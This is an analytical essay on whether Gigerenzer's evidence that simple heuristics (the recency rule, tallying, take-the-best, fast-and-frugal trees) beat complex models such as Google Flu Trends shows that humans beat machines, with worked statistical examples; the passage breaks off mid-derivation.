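# Do Simple Rules That Beat Complex Models Show That Humans Beat Machines?

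## What is the argument, and where does a rule take the place of a person?

A simple rule, or simple heuristic, is a fully specified decision procedure that needs few pieces of information and few or no fitted numbers (numbers estimated from past data). Each piece of information about a case, such as a defendant's age or a school's attendance rate, is called a cue. A complex model is a statistical or machine-learning model with many inputs or many fitted numbers. Since the 1970s, researchers have found many problems on which simple rules predict at least as well as complex models, often problems in which conditions change. Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist and director emeritus at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, has produced a good deal of this evidence. He concludes from it that human judgment still has an advantage over artificial intelligence (AI) when the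 future is uncertain. His 2022 book *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* is subtitled *Why Human Intelligence Still Beats Algorithms*.

### The flu forecast

In both the book and interviews, he cites as evidence Google Flu Trends, a program that used web searches to estimate what share of visits to US doctors were related to flu. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, publishes that share, but about a week late. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) recount the program's record in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*. Google's engineers selected 45 variables from 50 million search queries and combined them in a formula. On data from 2007 and 2008, its estimates had a mean correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. Then swine flu broke out in the spring of 2009, out of season, and the program missed it because the engineers had trained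 it on years in which flu came in winter. They added variables, but from August 2011 to September 2013 its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. Google shut it down in 2015.

Katsikopoulos and his co-authors, Gigerenzer among them, compared the program with the recency heuristic, the rule that predicts the next value will equal the latest one. With *o*ₜ for the CDC's figure in week *t* and *p*ₜ for the prediction, the whole rule is

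*p*ₜ = *o*ₜ₋₁

The rule requires no fitting. Each Friday the CDC publishes the figure for the previous week, and the rule uses it as the forecast for the current week. The main measure of accuracy was the mean absolute error, the average over all weeks of the gap |*p*ₜ − *o*ₜ|, in percentage points. From March 18, 2007 to August 9, 2015, every week for which Google's predictions exist, the program's mean absolute error was 0.38 and the rule's was 0.20. In *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, a book excerpt in Behavioral Scientist, Gigerenzer puts the average share of flu-related visits at 1.8 percent, so forecasting zero every week would have given an average error of 1.8 points. The rule had the smaller error in most weeks in each of the ten regions that the CDC monitors. Leaving out the period before the program's first revision hardly changes the result (0.38 for the program and 0.19 for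 the rule).

These numbers somewhat overstate the rule's advantage, because the main analysis used the CDC's final, revised figures, which nobody had on the Friday in question. In a footnote, Katsikopoulos and colleagues repeat the comparison with the first-published figures, for the weeks that have them. The program's error is then 0.42 and the rule's is 0.27. A linear regression on the same single input, with two fitted numbers updated every week, does slightly better than the rule at 0.24. In the main analysis the regression and the rule were almost indistinguishable, and on a median-based measure the rule stays ahead of the regression even with first-published figures. So under realistic conditions the rule still clearly beats the program, but it cuts the error by about a third rather than by nearly half.

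Simplicity alone doesn't explain the win. A seasonal version of the rule, which predicts that this week's figure will equal the figure from the same week a year earlier, also relies on one data point and has no fitted numbers, but its error was 0.73, almost twice the program's. The econometrician Jennifer Castle argues in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2021) that what matters is how fast a forecasting method adapts to a shift, and that complex models can adapt fast too.

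In a simplified version of her case, the weekly figures scatter independently around a level µ with variance σ², and the level then jumps by δ without anyone noticing. A forecaster who keeps predicting µ is off by δ on average in every week that follows, with an expected squared error of σ² + δ². The recency heuristic, which predicts last week's figure, misses the jump in the week it happens. From the next week on, its average error is zero again because last week's figure already includes the jump, but its expected squared error is 2σ² because the noise in last week's figure adds to the noise in this week's. Whether a person or a machine applies it, the rule therefore does better than predicting µ if the jump is larger than σ, the ordinary scatter, and worse while the level stays at µ.

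In this comparison, a flu-forecasting formula with no fitted numbers beat one with 45 variables and its successors, which had even more. No person made a forecast.

### From "human intelligence" to "simple algorithm"

In the Behavioral Scientist excerpt, Gigerenzer first contrasts complex algorithms with human intelligence, but later contrasts them with a one-line formula. He says that after 2009 the engineers could either make the program more complex or follow what he calls the stable-world principle. According to this principle, complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plentiful data, while human intelligence has evolved to deal with uncertainty. He then concludes that the complex algorithm "should be simplified", without bringing in a human forecaster. He later faults the engineers for never having considered "a simple algorithm", and introduces the formula,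 the recency heuristic, as a "brain algorithm" because people rely on recent experience when conditions are unstable.

The research paper contains almost the same principle, called the "unstable-world principle". In that version, simple heuristics tend to work well when the future may differ from the past in unpredictable ways, and more complex algorithms work well in more stable situations. The book has "human intelligence" in place of "simple heuristics". The flu comparison is evidence for the paper's version, but it is evidence for the book's version only when combined with a further claim about how well people forecast.

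Gigerenzer also anticipates the complaint that all this happened by 2015 and algorithms have improved since. He answers that the principle "applies to all algorithms that use the past to predict an indeterminable future". Taken literally, this includes the recency heuristic, which uses a very small amount of past data. He presumably means algorithms that use a lot of it.

In interviews he moves faster from the rule to the person. Asked in Fractal's *Human decision making in the time of growing automation* why the human mind can still do better than AI in some situations, he replies that nobody has shown that complex models do better under uncertainty than the simple rules human intelligence relies on. He then tells the flu story. He advises anyone offered an AI product for an uncertain situation to "keep away from current AI applications and solve these problems yourself". In its notes to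 *Why AI Still Loses to Humans*, a conversation with him, El Podcast promises to explain "why human judgment outperforms AI" and lists simple heuristics beating big data on elections and flu among the topics. He has continued to discuss the theme since the program that prompted it ended. The chapter list of Nahai (2026), *Intuition, Heuristics & Prediction*, shows him returning to stable and unstable worlds in an episode about the limits of large language models.

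Readers have taken the point the same way. In *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World*, a journal review of the book, Forbes (2024) concludes that the uncertainty of economic and social life favours human heuristics over rules that an AI system adopts or models. Forbes also credits people with a "comparative advantage" in some decisions, which means they give up less of other work to make them. Absolute advantage means doing a task better than someone or something else. Forecast errors are direct evidence only of absolute advantage.

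### The argument in premises

Written out, the argument looks like this:

1. Under uncertainty, simple rules predict better than complex models.
2. People deal with uncertainty by using simple rules.
3. Therefore, under uncertainty, people predict better than machines.

Gigerenzer (2023), in *Psychological AI*, uses "uncertainty" in the decision-theory sense, to mean ill-defined situations in which nobody can list all possible future states and their consequences. A lottery with known prizes and odds involves "risk" instead. Chess and Go have fixed rules, and Gigerenzer groups them with the stable situations in which complex algorithms perform well.

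There is decent evidence that simple rules often beat complex models under uncertainty, but much less that they always do. Katsikopoulos and his co-authors cite a review of 97 comparisons from the forecasting literature in which complexity raised the error by 27 percent on average. Gigerenzer himself reports a later flu study in which none of four more complex models beat the recency heuristic at forecasting one to two weeks ahead. At three to four weeks, the rule's predictive power faded and a neural network predicted best. Castle adds that a highly complex model won the M4 competition, a large contest among forecasting methods. A careful version of the premise would specify the forecast horizon and the kind of change.

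There is also evidence that people use simple rules. The idea that recent experience comes to mind most easily goes back to the philosopher Thomas Brown's "law of recency" of 1838, and later research suggests that people rely on recency selectively, when the more distant past is a poor guide. But even if both premises are true, it doesn't follow that humans beat machines.

Let *R* be the average error of a machine that runs the simple rule, *C* that of the complex model, and *H* that of a person. In the flu comparison, *R* was smaller than *C* (0.20 against 0.38). People beat the complex model only if *H* is also smaller than *C*, but nothing so far relates *H* to *R* or *C*. The conclusion follows if we add the missing premise that people do at least as well as a machine running the same rule (*H* ≤ *R*).

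People still don't beat machines in general. A computer can run the recency heuristic at least as easily as Google's formula, so *H* ≤ *R* guarantees people only a tie with the better of the two machines. To show that humans win outright, a defender of the argument has to either show that people do strictly better than the rule or use "machine" to mean "complex model".

A weaker assumption is that a forecaster has the recency heuristic in mind but strays from it by *d* percentage points on average. Her mean absolute error then can't exceed 0.20 + *d*, so she is certain to beat Google's program as long as *d* is below 0.18 (or below 0.15 with the first-published figures). That leeway is about a tenth of the average share of flu visits. Straying further might help or hurt her, depending on whether she has good reasons for it. The flu study has no data on whether people stay close to the rule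 or whether they have good reasons when they leave it, so both would have to be measured.

The argument depends largely on what "using a simple rule" means. Someone who looks up last week's figure on the CDC's website and writes it down is making a mechanical prediction, one that comes from applying a fixed procedure the same way every time, whoever or whatever applies it. Her *d* is zero, and she ties exactly with the computer. Someone who reads the news, remembers a few bad winters and arrives at a number is using unaided judgment, which means she reaches her own verdict without following a written rule or a model. She may give recent weeks a lot of weight, but she doesn't have to. The advice to solve the problem yourself could mean either activity, but the rule's track record is evidence only for the mechanical one.

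### Collins's objection and the other way of classing the rules

Jason Collins, who writes about behavioural science and has long admired much of Gigerenzer's research, stated the objection early and clearly in *Simple Heuristics That Make Algorithms Smart*, an essay in Behavioral Scientist. He accepts that simple heuristics are powerful and that people use them, but in his view this does not show that people outperform the same heuristics, or other simple models, when an algorithm applies them consistently. The usual debate compares people with complex statistical models, and Collins points out a third option, which is to apply simple rules mechanically.

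He also thinks people will do worse than the rules they use because their judgments are inconsistent. He cites a study in which nine radiologists judged the same cases of gastric ulcer on separate occasions. Their two sets of judgments correlated at 0.60 to 0.92, and they contradicted themselves around 20 percent of the time. A fixed rule gives the same answer to the same case every time. Collins takes the success of applying rules mechanically as a sign that people either don't use the simple models for many decisions or use them inconsistently. If he is right, this weakens the premise that people rely on simple rules.

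Most of the contests between people and algorithms that Collins knew of took place in fairly stable environments with at least some data. The heuristics that people use should do best in unstable environments, and he thought it possible that heuristics in human minds might outperform more mechanical approaches there, though he did not claim to know. This is a fair concession, and it matters because Gigerenzer's argument is about unstable environments.

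The objection draws on a research tradition that classes simple rules with machines. The psychologist Paul Meehl began it in 1954 with *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book that compared clinicians' judgments with statistical methods. Collins writes in Behavioral Scientist that many of the "statistical" methods in Meehl's book simply counted the factors for and against a diagnosis, and that the most complicated were regressions, probably worked out by hand. In the large literature that followed, statistical methods usually beat or matched human judgment. Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, showed in 1979 that linear formulas could outperform clinical judgment even when nobody had optimised their weights.

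Gigerenzer's group uses the term "tallying" for counting the cues for and against an answer, with all cues weighted equally. The flu paper lists tallying among its simple heuristics, cites Dawes for it, and traces it to people's basic capacity to add. The same list includes the fast-and-frugal tree, a decision tree that asks one yes-or-no question at a time and can give its answer after each. Tallying therefore appears in Dawes's work as a statistical method that beats human experts, and in Gigerenzer's as a piece of human psychology that beats statistical methods. Its predictions are the same under both descriptions, so if tallying wins a contest, whether people or machines get the credit depends on how it is classified.

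Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist whose work on bias Gigerenzer has long disputed, drew the opposite practical lesson from Meehl's tradition. In *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"*, Kahneman (2019) reports that when a researcher fits a simple equation to each clinician's many predictions, without using the true outcomes, the equation predicts the outcomes better than the clinician does. He attributes this to noise, the random variation in human judgment, which the equation removes. His advice is to "replace humans by algorithms whenever possible". The introduction to Gigerenzer's book, part of which Rowe (2025) reprints in *From the Page*, cites that sentence as an example of the view the book opposes.

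Kahneman's and Gigerenzer's evidence conflicts less than their advice does. In Kahneman's evidence, simple equations beat people (*R* < *H*), and in Gigerenzer's, simple rules beat complex models (*R* < *C*). Both results can hold on the same task, in which case the simple rule would come first and either the person or the complex model could come second.

### A more charitable reading

Perhaps Gigerenzer doesn't mean the argument in the form above. His research papers make a narrower and better case. In *We favor formal models of heuristics rather than lists of loose dichotomies*, Marewski, Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer call their heuristics "computational models" and measure how often these go wrong by analysis, computer simulation and experiment. Gigerenzer defines "psychological AI" as the use of psychological principles to design machine algorithms, and his first example is the recency heuristic.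 The rule then comes from human psychology, but a computer can run it. Since September 2025, a research group at ZiF, an interdisciplinary research centre in Bielefeld, has been exploring how to design robust AI algorithms from models of how people and insects decide. Gigerenzer and two other researchers discuss this work in Interspaces' *Robust Decision Heuristics for Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

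On this reading, his target is needless complexity. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) say much the same in *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, where they ask which situations favour complex models and which favour simple ones. They call the study of this fit between a strategy and its environment ecological rationality. They mainly recommend that anyone who builds a complex model should test it against a simple heuristic, which Castle, otherwise a critic, considers uncontroversial. None of this requires people to forecast well. Even the advice to avoid current AI applications becomes reasonable if the products are opaque complex models and the buyer has a good simple rule to use instead.

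The popular work is harder to interpret this way. Collins (2018), in *Gerd Gigerenzer's Gut Feelings*, praises the academic essays but finds the popular books less nuanced and more strident. Gigerenzer's comments about courts show this contrast. In *Staying Smart in a Smart World*, an interview with Behavioral Scientist, he warns against algorithms that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime and recommends training the experts instead. *Psychological AI*, published a year after the book, describes a rule for a related problem, predicting whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. The rule adds up points for two cues, age and earlier failures to appear. It matched machine-learning models that used all 64 available features and, according to Gigerenzer, outperformed professional judges.

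## Can a machine run these rules, and does their success depend on who runs them?

A computer can run a rule only if the rule specifies every step. Researchers on simple heuristics adopted this standard early. In *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) summarize the book that presented their group's programme a year earlier. They want every heuristic to be precise enough to write as a computer program. Each one needs a search rule (which information to look up, and in what order), a stopping rule (when to stop looking) and a decision rule (how to turn the information into an answer).

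### The rules in full

The recency heuristic looks up the latest value, stops there, and repeats it as the forecast. In their reply to Castle and other commentators, Katsikopoulos and colleagues add a close relative, the trend-recency heuristic, which predicts that the latest change will repeat itself:

*p*ₜ = *o*ₜ₋₁ + (*o*ₜ₋₁ − *o*ₜ₋₂)

If the share of flu visits has just gone from 1.5 to 1.8 percent, recency predicts 1.8 and trend-recency predicts 2.1.

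Managers use the hiatus rule to guess whether a past customer will buy again. The rule uses only the time since the customer's last purchase, not how often or how much the customer bought before. If that time exceeds a fixed limit, such as nine months, the rule classifies the customer as inactive. Otherwise, it classifies the customer as active.

Tallying counts all of its cues and never stops early. To sort cases into two categories, someone fixes a list of *n* yes-or-no cues and a threshold *k*, and a case goes into the first category if at least *k* cues point that way. Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer (2022), in *Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics*, give the example of Allan Lichtman's "Keys to the White House", 13 true-or-false questions about a US presidential election. If at least eight answers favour the party in power, Lichtman predicts that it will win. To choose between two options,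 tallying picks the one that more cues favour.

Take-the-best is also a rule for choosing between two options, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants, but it decides on a single cue. It needs the cues in order of validity. The validity of a cue is

*v* = *C* / (*C* + *W*)

where *C* and *W* are the numbers of right and wrong answers the cue gives in those pairs where the two options differ on it. Suppose that in 50 pairs of cities only one of the two has a football team in the top league, and that in 40 of those pairs the city with the team is larger. The validity of the cue is then 0.8. The search starts with the most valid cue and stops at the first one on which the two options differ. Take-the-best chooses the option that this cue favours, and if no cue separates the two, it guesses.

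A fast-and-frugal tree with *m* questions in a fixed order has *m* + 1 exits (points at which it gives an answer). Each question has one exit, except the last, which has two. Wang and colleagues show four such trees with three questions each. One describes how people decide whether to forgive someone, and another describes how London magistrates decide on bail. The other two are instructions, one for soldiers at a checkpoint and one for doctors in an emergency room.

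### Three questions about a heart patient

Green and Mehr developed the emergency-room tree in the 1990s for a Michigan hospital, where doctors had to decide whether a patient with a suspected heart attack should go to the coronary care unit or a regular nursing bed. Raab and Gigerenzer (2015) list its three questions in *The power of simplicity*. The tree, with the exits added, runs as follows.

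1. Does the electrocardiogram show a certain anomaly, known as ST segment changes? If yes, send the patient to the coronary care unit. If no, go on.
2. Is chest pain the chief complaint? If no, assign a regular bed. If yes, go on.
3. Is any one of a short list of other factors present, such as the use of nitroglycerin against chest pain? If yes, send the patient to the coronary care unit. If no, assign a regular bed.

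The table shows four invented patients. The last column gives the result of a tally that weights the three questions equally and assigns a patient to the coronary care unit if at least two answers are yes.

| Patient | ST changes | Chest pain first | Other factor | Tree | Tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no | coronary care, after 1 question | regular bed (1 of 3) |
| B | no | no | yes | regular bed, after 2 questions | regular bed (1 of 3) |
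| C | no | yes | yes | coronary care, after 3 questions | coronary care (2 of 3) |
| D | no | yes | no | regular bed, after 3 questions | regular bed (1 of 3) |

Patient A came in short of breath and has an abnormal electrocardiogram but nothing else on the list. The tree sends A to coronary care at once, regardless of what the doctor finds out afterwards. The tally requires two yeses, so it assigns A a regular bed. Three yes-or-no answers allow eight kinds of patient, and A's is the only kind for which the two rules give different results. Changing the tally's threshold doesn't make the rules match. If one yes is enough, the tally also sends B and D to coronary care, and if it takes three, C gets a regular bed.

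### Take-the-best as a weighted sum

The tree and the tally give different results for patient A because the tree weights the electrocardiogram more heavily than the other two answers combined. We can write this weighting as ordinary arithmetic, which is easiest to see with take-the-best.

Take three cues in order of validity and give them the weights 4, 2 and 1. Option X has the first cue in its favour, and option Y has the other two. Take-the-best stops at the first cue and picks X. The weighted sum gives X 4 points and Y 3, so it also picks X, while a tally picks Y by two cues to one. If X and Y tie on the first cue and differ on the second, the second is worth 2 points and the third can return at most 1, so the weighted sum again follows the first cue that separates the options. This holds for every possible pair. Wang and colleagues give the general condition, which Martignon and Hoffrage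 proved in 2002: a linear rule makes the same choices as take-the-best whenever each weight is larger than the sum of all the weights after it,

*w*ⱼ > *w*ⱼ₊₁ + *w*ⱼ₊₂ + …

They call such weights noncompensatory because the later cues can never make up for an earlier one. Their example is 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16.

The same weights reproduce Green and Mehr's tree. A yes to the three questions scores 4, 2 and 1 points respectively, and everyone with at least 3 points goes to coronary care. Patients A, B, C and D then score 4, 1, 3 and 2, so A and C go to coronary care, as they do in the tree. Moving the cut-off gives other trees. With a cut-off of 1, any yes is enough. With 5, a patient needs the abnormal electrocardiogram and at least one other yes, and with 7, all three. These four cut-offs (1, 3, 5 and 7) correspond to the four ways of placing the exits on a tree with three questions in this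 order. According to Wang and colleagues, Luan and co-authors proved a more general version of this in 2011, showing that choosing where the exits go amounts to choosing how much evidence to require before raising the alarm. If missing a heart attack is worse than wasting a bed, an early exit to coronary care makes sense.

A doctor who stops after one question and a computer that weights and adds all three answers can reach the same verdict on every patient, which makes them equally accurate. The two procedures still differ in effort, which matters in an emergency room, and as theories of how people think.

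Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of 51 real data sets by Özgür Şimşek, a co-author of the flu study, that measured how often take-the-best and a linear rule are guaranteed to agree. Agreement is guaranteed when the weights are noncompensatory, or when one option is at least as good as the other on every cue (or on every running total of cues, counted from the top of the order). In half of the data sets, these conditions covered more than 90 percent of the decisions. This makes the success of take-the-best much less surprising, because on most pairs the cues it ignores would not have changed the answer.

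### Machines that run the rules, and machines that fit them

Gigerenzer's group never restricted its heuristics to people. In the abstract of their 2000 summary, Todd and Gigerenzer offer them for "both living organisms and artificial systems". They open the summary with another heart-attack tree, which the statistician Leo Breiman and his colleagues had designed for patients already in hospital. A systolic blood pressure below 91 means high risk. Otherwise, patients under 62.5 years count as low risk, and for older patients the risk depends on whether they have sinus tachycardia, a fast heartbeat. Todd and Gigerenzer write that this tree could describe how an unaided human mind decides or "could be built into an emergency-room machine".

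The word "heuristic" once meant a method that makes computers smart, as Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) recall in *Homo Heuristicus*. In the 1970s, Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky began using it to explain why people make mistakes. Gigerenzer has spent much of his career defending people's use of heuristics, but artificial-intelligence researchers had never stopped using the word for methods that computers run.

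Building a rule is harder than running it, because someone or something has to choose the cues, their order, the cut-offs and the exits. Software now does much of this too. *Can You Explain That, Better?* (2018), a study of text analysis for software engineers, describes a program that builds every possible arrangement of exits for a tree of a given depth. Four questions give 16 trees, counting both ways of assigning the last question's two exits. The program tests them all on past cases and applies the most successful one to new cases. *Applications of Psychological Science for Actionable Analytics* (2018) calls fast-and-frugal trees a data-mining algorithm "taken from psychological science".

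Other researchers have fitted such trees to many kinds of data. In *Active learning with human heuristics*, an algorithm splits each measurement at its median and builds a tree of at most three questions, in one case to tell two varieties of raisin apart. *Translating predictive models into clinical practice* presents two trees, fitted to routine hospital data, for predicting which patients will become delirious after surgery. People made the final choice among several candidate trees, preferring those with fewer cues when accuracy was similar. The trees in *Learning Treatment Allocations with Risk Control Under Partial Identifiability* (2025) are for assigning treatments to patients. The algorithm grows them one question at a time, follows both exits at each step, and then chooses the tree that scores best on its objective. A hundred runs on real data took 10 to 15 minutes on a laptop.

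In these examples, a person might still apply the finished tree, but *Knowledge-based and Data-driven Reasoning and Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022) describes a software agent that applies its trees itself. The agent joins a team of guards in a simulated battle without knowing how its teammates or the attackers will behave. It learns fast-and-frugal trees from about 10,000 recorded examples of their moves and uses the trees to predict what they will do next.

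Gigerenzer calls designs of this kind psychological AI. Katsikopoulos and colleagues trace the idea to Herbert Simon, the economist and computing pioneer who wanted to make computers smart by studying how people decide. Besides the recency heuristic, Gigerenzer cites the finding from memory research that people recall less precise numbers better. He proposes using this finding to design algorithms that predict whether an offender will commit another crime. Wang and colleagues complain that current AI has drifted from Simon's vision, and they want researchers to build heuristics into AI.

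The group at ZiF in Bielefeld is working on this task until August 2028. Gigerenzer, Şimşek and Katsikopoulos lead it with Mohan Sridharan, who works on robots in Edinburgh. The group's web page lists tallying, sequential search and fast-and-frugal trees as its methods, and the group has held workshops in December 2025 and in the summer of 2026. Three of the leaders told Interspaces that their research extends to robot soccer. The group also wants to learn about people and insects by building machines that decide as they might. This work would make little sense if the rules stopped working well when a machine applied them.

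### Why fewer fitted numbers can mean better predictions

It still needs explaining why a rule that ignores most of the data can beat a model that uses all of it. Gigerenzer and Brighton rely on a standard result from statistics, which splits the expected squared error of a prediction method into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Suppose we fit the method many times, each time to a different sample of past cases. Bias is the gap between the average prediction and the truth. Variance measures how widely the predictions scatter around their average. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method can predict.

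In a small example of the trade-off, a quantity varies around a mean of 10.3 with a variance of 1. One forecaster always predicts 10. Her bias of 0.3 adds its square, 0.09, to the unavoidable error, and her variance is zero because she doesn't use any data. Another forecaster predicts the average of the last *n* observations, which has no bias but adds a variance of 1/*n*. That variance is 0.20 after 5 observations and 0.05 after 20, so the fixed guess is more accurate on average with up to 11 observations, and the sample average is more accurate from 12 on. A fixed guess of 7 would have been less accurate from the first observation. A rule without fitted numbers therefore has low variance automatically, but its bias is low only if whoever chose it had some luck or knowledge.

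Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same thing with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fit curves of increasing flexibility to random samples of 30 days. More flexible curves matched the sampled days better, but a fairly simple one, a polynomial of degree 4, best predicted the other days. They also invented a climate whose true temperature curve was a polynomial of degree 3. There, a degree-2 curve predicted better than a degree-10 curve, even though only the degree-10 curve could take the true shape, because the degree-10 curve also fit the chance variation in each sample.

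The relevant simplification in take-the-best is that it orders cues by working out each one's validity separately, ignoring the overlap between them. A "greedy" version accounts for the overlap by recalculating the validity of the remaining cues using only the pairs that earlier cues left undecided. This version fits past data better, but it was worse than plain take-the-best at predicting which of two German cities is larger, and about as good as much more complex machine-learning methods.

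Gigerenzer and Brighton then ran both versions in two artificial environments where they knew the truth. The greedy version won where the cues were unrelated and had noncompensatory weights, even though plain take-the-best had no bias there. Plain take-the-best won where every cue was closely tied to the answer but some cues separated two options more often than others. In both cases, nearly all of the difference came from variance. A computer made all the predictions, so changes in cue order and environment were enough to reverse the result.

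The amount of training data can also reverse which method performs better. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, reanalysed a data set on the sale prices of 22 houses. Take-the-best beat linear regression when both were trained on 20 pairs of houses, but lost to it when they were trained on 100. Wang and colleagues report that, in simulations, fast-and-frugal trees with well-chosen exits outperformed models that optimise their decision threshold, but only when those models had fewer than about 500 cases to learn from.

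Castle objects that large models don't have to overfit, that is, mistake accidents in the past data for lasting patterns. A strict filter can discard nearly all the useless variables before the model forecasts anything. With 10,000 irrelevant candidates and a significance level of 0.0001, only one would pass on average. Katsikopoulos and colleagues reply that she offers no evidence that this works in practice, and that Google's program failed despite drastic filtering of search terms. Their example doesn't fully answer her objection, because an out-of-season flu wave is a different problem from overfitting.

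### When the world shifts

The split of prediction error into bias and variance, as Gigerenzer and Brighton use it, assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Katsikopoulos and colleagues call testing under this condition out-of-sample. They contrast it with out-of-population testing, where the forecasts are for a different place or a future that may have changed. Gigerenzer's claims about uncertainty are mostly about changed futures, so they need an explanation that covers change.

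Here is one with numbers. Suppose that a series follows the equation

*y*ₜ = *c* + 0.5*y*ₜ₋₁ + noise

Each value in the series is the sum of a constant *c*, half the previous value, and an independent random disturbance with mean zero and variance 1. At first, *c* is 1, and the series settles around an average of 2. A statistician who has estimated the equation perfectly forecasts each value as 1 + 0.5*y*ₜ₋₁, where *y*ₜ₋₁ is the previous value. Then *c* jumps to 3 without her noticing.

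From then on, her model's forecasts are too low by 2 on average in every period, because the constant is off by 2 and everything else is right. The recency heuristic also misses by 2 on average at first. The average of the series moves from 2 to 4 in the period of the jump, then to 5, 5.5 and 5.75 on its way to a new level of 6, and the heuristic's forecast is always one step behind. The heuristic's average error therefore shrinks as the steps get smaller.

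| Period | Average of the series | Average error, old model | Average error, recency | Expected squared error, old model | Expected squared error, recency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 1 (the jump) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5.33 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2.33 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 5.75 | 2 | 0.25 | 5 | 1.40 |

In calm periods the model forecasts better than recency. Recency carries the last disturbance over into its forecast, so its error variance is 1.33, a third more than that of the noise alone. After a jump, recency does better. Over the four periods starting with the jump, its expected squared errors total about 9.4 less than the model's, which offsets its extra error in roughly 28 calm periods. Once the statistician changes the constant in her model to 3, the model forecasts better again. If jumps come once in a thousand periods and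 she notices each one quickly, recency is a poor choice.

Castle's own derivation is more general. The process can be of any complexity, and she assumes only that its long-run average shifts at some point without warning. As with the simple jump in flu levels, a forecast tied to the old average stays wrong by about the size of the shift, while recency misses once but has double the error variance. Recency recovers because the latest observation already reflects the shift and every other influence on it, including those nobody has measured.

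In the example above, the statistician's model also uses last period's value, so it picks up half of the change in level and ends up 2 too low instead of 4. Recency's variance is a third higher than the model's, instead of double, because neighbouring values resemble each other. For an equation of this type with *φ* in place of 0.5, the ratio of the two variances is 2/(1 + *φ*), which is 2 when neighbouring values are unrelated and approaches 1 as *φ* does. But recency also takes longer to recover. In their reply, Katsikopoulos and colleagues describe Castle's process as linear and say that recency has no bias in the period after the shift. This is right if the average moves in a single step, but if the constant jumps and the series takes time to catch up, as here, the bias fades over several periods.

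Castle points out that recency cannot handle the exponential growth of an epidemic. If cases double every week, from 100 to 200 to 400, recency predicts 200 when the answer is 400, and it will be short by half every week for as long as the growth lasts. Trend-recency predicts 300 and is short by a quarter. For flu, where growth soon turns into decline, Katsikopoulos and colleagues tried trend-recency and a version that adds only part of the latest change (44 percent, a figure fitted to earlier data). Both were only slightly more accurate than plain recency by mean absolute error.

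This fits Castle's view that adaptability matters more than simplicity, and she points to methods that build the same quick correction into large models. A machine can also make this correction with a simple rule. In the table, recency recovers because its input is the latest value, which a spreadsheet can use as soon as someone enters it.

### Simple rules as extreme cases of regression

Parpart, Jones and Love provide the most direct evidence that tallying and take-the-best belong to the same family as the statistical models they compete with. They start from ridge regression, a common tool in machine learning. Ordinary regression chooses a set of weights *w* for the cues *X* so that the squared gaps to the known outcomes *y* are as small as possible. Ridge regression adds a penalty for large weights and minimises

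‖*y* − *Xw*‖² + *θ*‖*w*‖²

With *θ* = 0 this is ordinary regression. As *θ* grows, it takes more evidence to move a weight away from zero. In Bayesian terms, the penalty is a prior, a belief about the weights that the forecaster holds before seeing any data, and a higher *θ* means a stronger belief.

They then assume that the forecaster knows which way each cue points, so no weight can have the wrong sign. As the prior gets stronger, all the weights shrink towards zero and become equal. The shrinking doesn't affect a choice between two options, since weights of 0.001 for every cue pick the same option as weights of 1. At the extreme, the rule is tallying, because all its weights are equal, and the data no longer influence them.

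Take-the-best needs a different model, in which the prior suppresses only the information about how the cues overlap. When the prior is infinitely strong, each cue's weight depends only on its validity, *v*, and equals 2*v* − 1. Cues with validities of 0.8, 0.75 and 0.6 get weights of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. Suppose the first cue favours option X and the other two favour Y. A forecaster who follows the largest weight chooses X, as in take-the-best, while one who counts the cues on each side chooses Y, as in tallying. The prior alone therefore doesn't produce take-the-best. Parpart and colleagues have to add the instruction to follow the largest weight, which is the decision rule of take-the-best in another form.

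Ordinary regression and the heuristic are the two ends of a range of models, and the models between them have priors of medium strength. Parpart and colleagues tested this range on 20 data sets that Gigerenzer's group had used to show how well its heuristics perform, on topics from house prices to the sleep of mammals. They trained the model that leads to tallying on 10 to 115 pairs and repeated each test 1,000 times. A model from the middle of the range predicted best in all 20 data sets. They conclude that throwing information away is rarely if ever the best policy, and that heuristics do well because their built-in assumptions come close to how the world is.

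This is a serious challenge to the slogan that less is more, though somewhat weaker than it sounds. The test results reveal the best strength for the prior, but a forecaster who has seen only ten pairs would have to choose it without them. The tests also don't include any change in the world, because the training and test pairs were drawn at random from the same data set. A prior of medium strength fitted to ordinary winters might have been no help to someone forecasting flu in the spring of 2009. Still, it is mathematically true, regardless of the tests, that certain regression models become tallying or take-the-best when their priors become extreme.

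Parpart and colleagues also leave open whether people use heuristics. The brain may rely on them because it can't run the intermediate models, which perform better. Or it may run those more sophisticated models, and heuristics may match people's choices well only because they resemble them.

### Where a person would come in

None of these explanations depends on who applies the rule. Bias and variance depend on the method, the environment and the amount of data. Recency's advantage after a jump depends on the size of the jump, the noise, and how long the statistician takes to notice it. The strength of a prior is a number in an equation. If a nurse and a computer go through Green and Mehr's three questions in the same order and get the same answers, they send the same patients to coronary care.

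A few heuristics do take their input from a person, for example from whether she has heard of a city. Otherwise a person affects the accuracy of a rule only by departing from it. Let *e* be the amount by which the outcome exceeds the rule's forecast, and let *u* be the adjustment that a person makes to that forecast. The error that remains is *e* − *u*, and its expected square is

E[*e*²] − 2E[*eu*] + E[*u*²]

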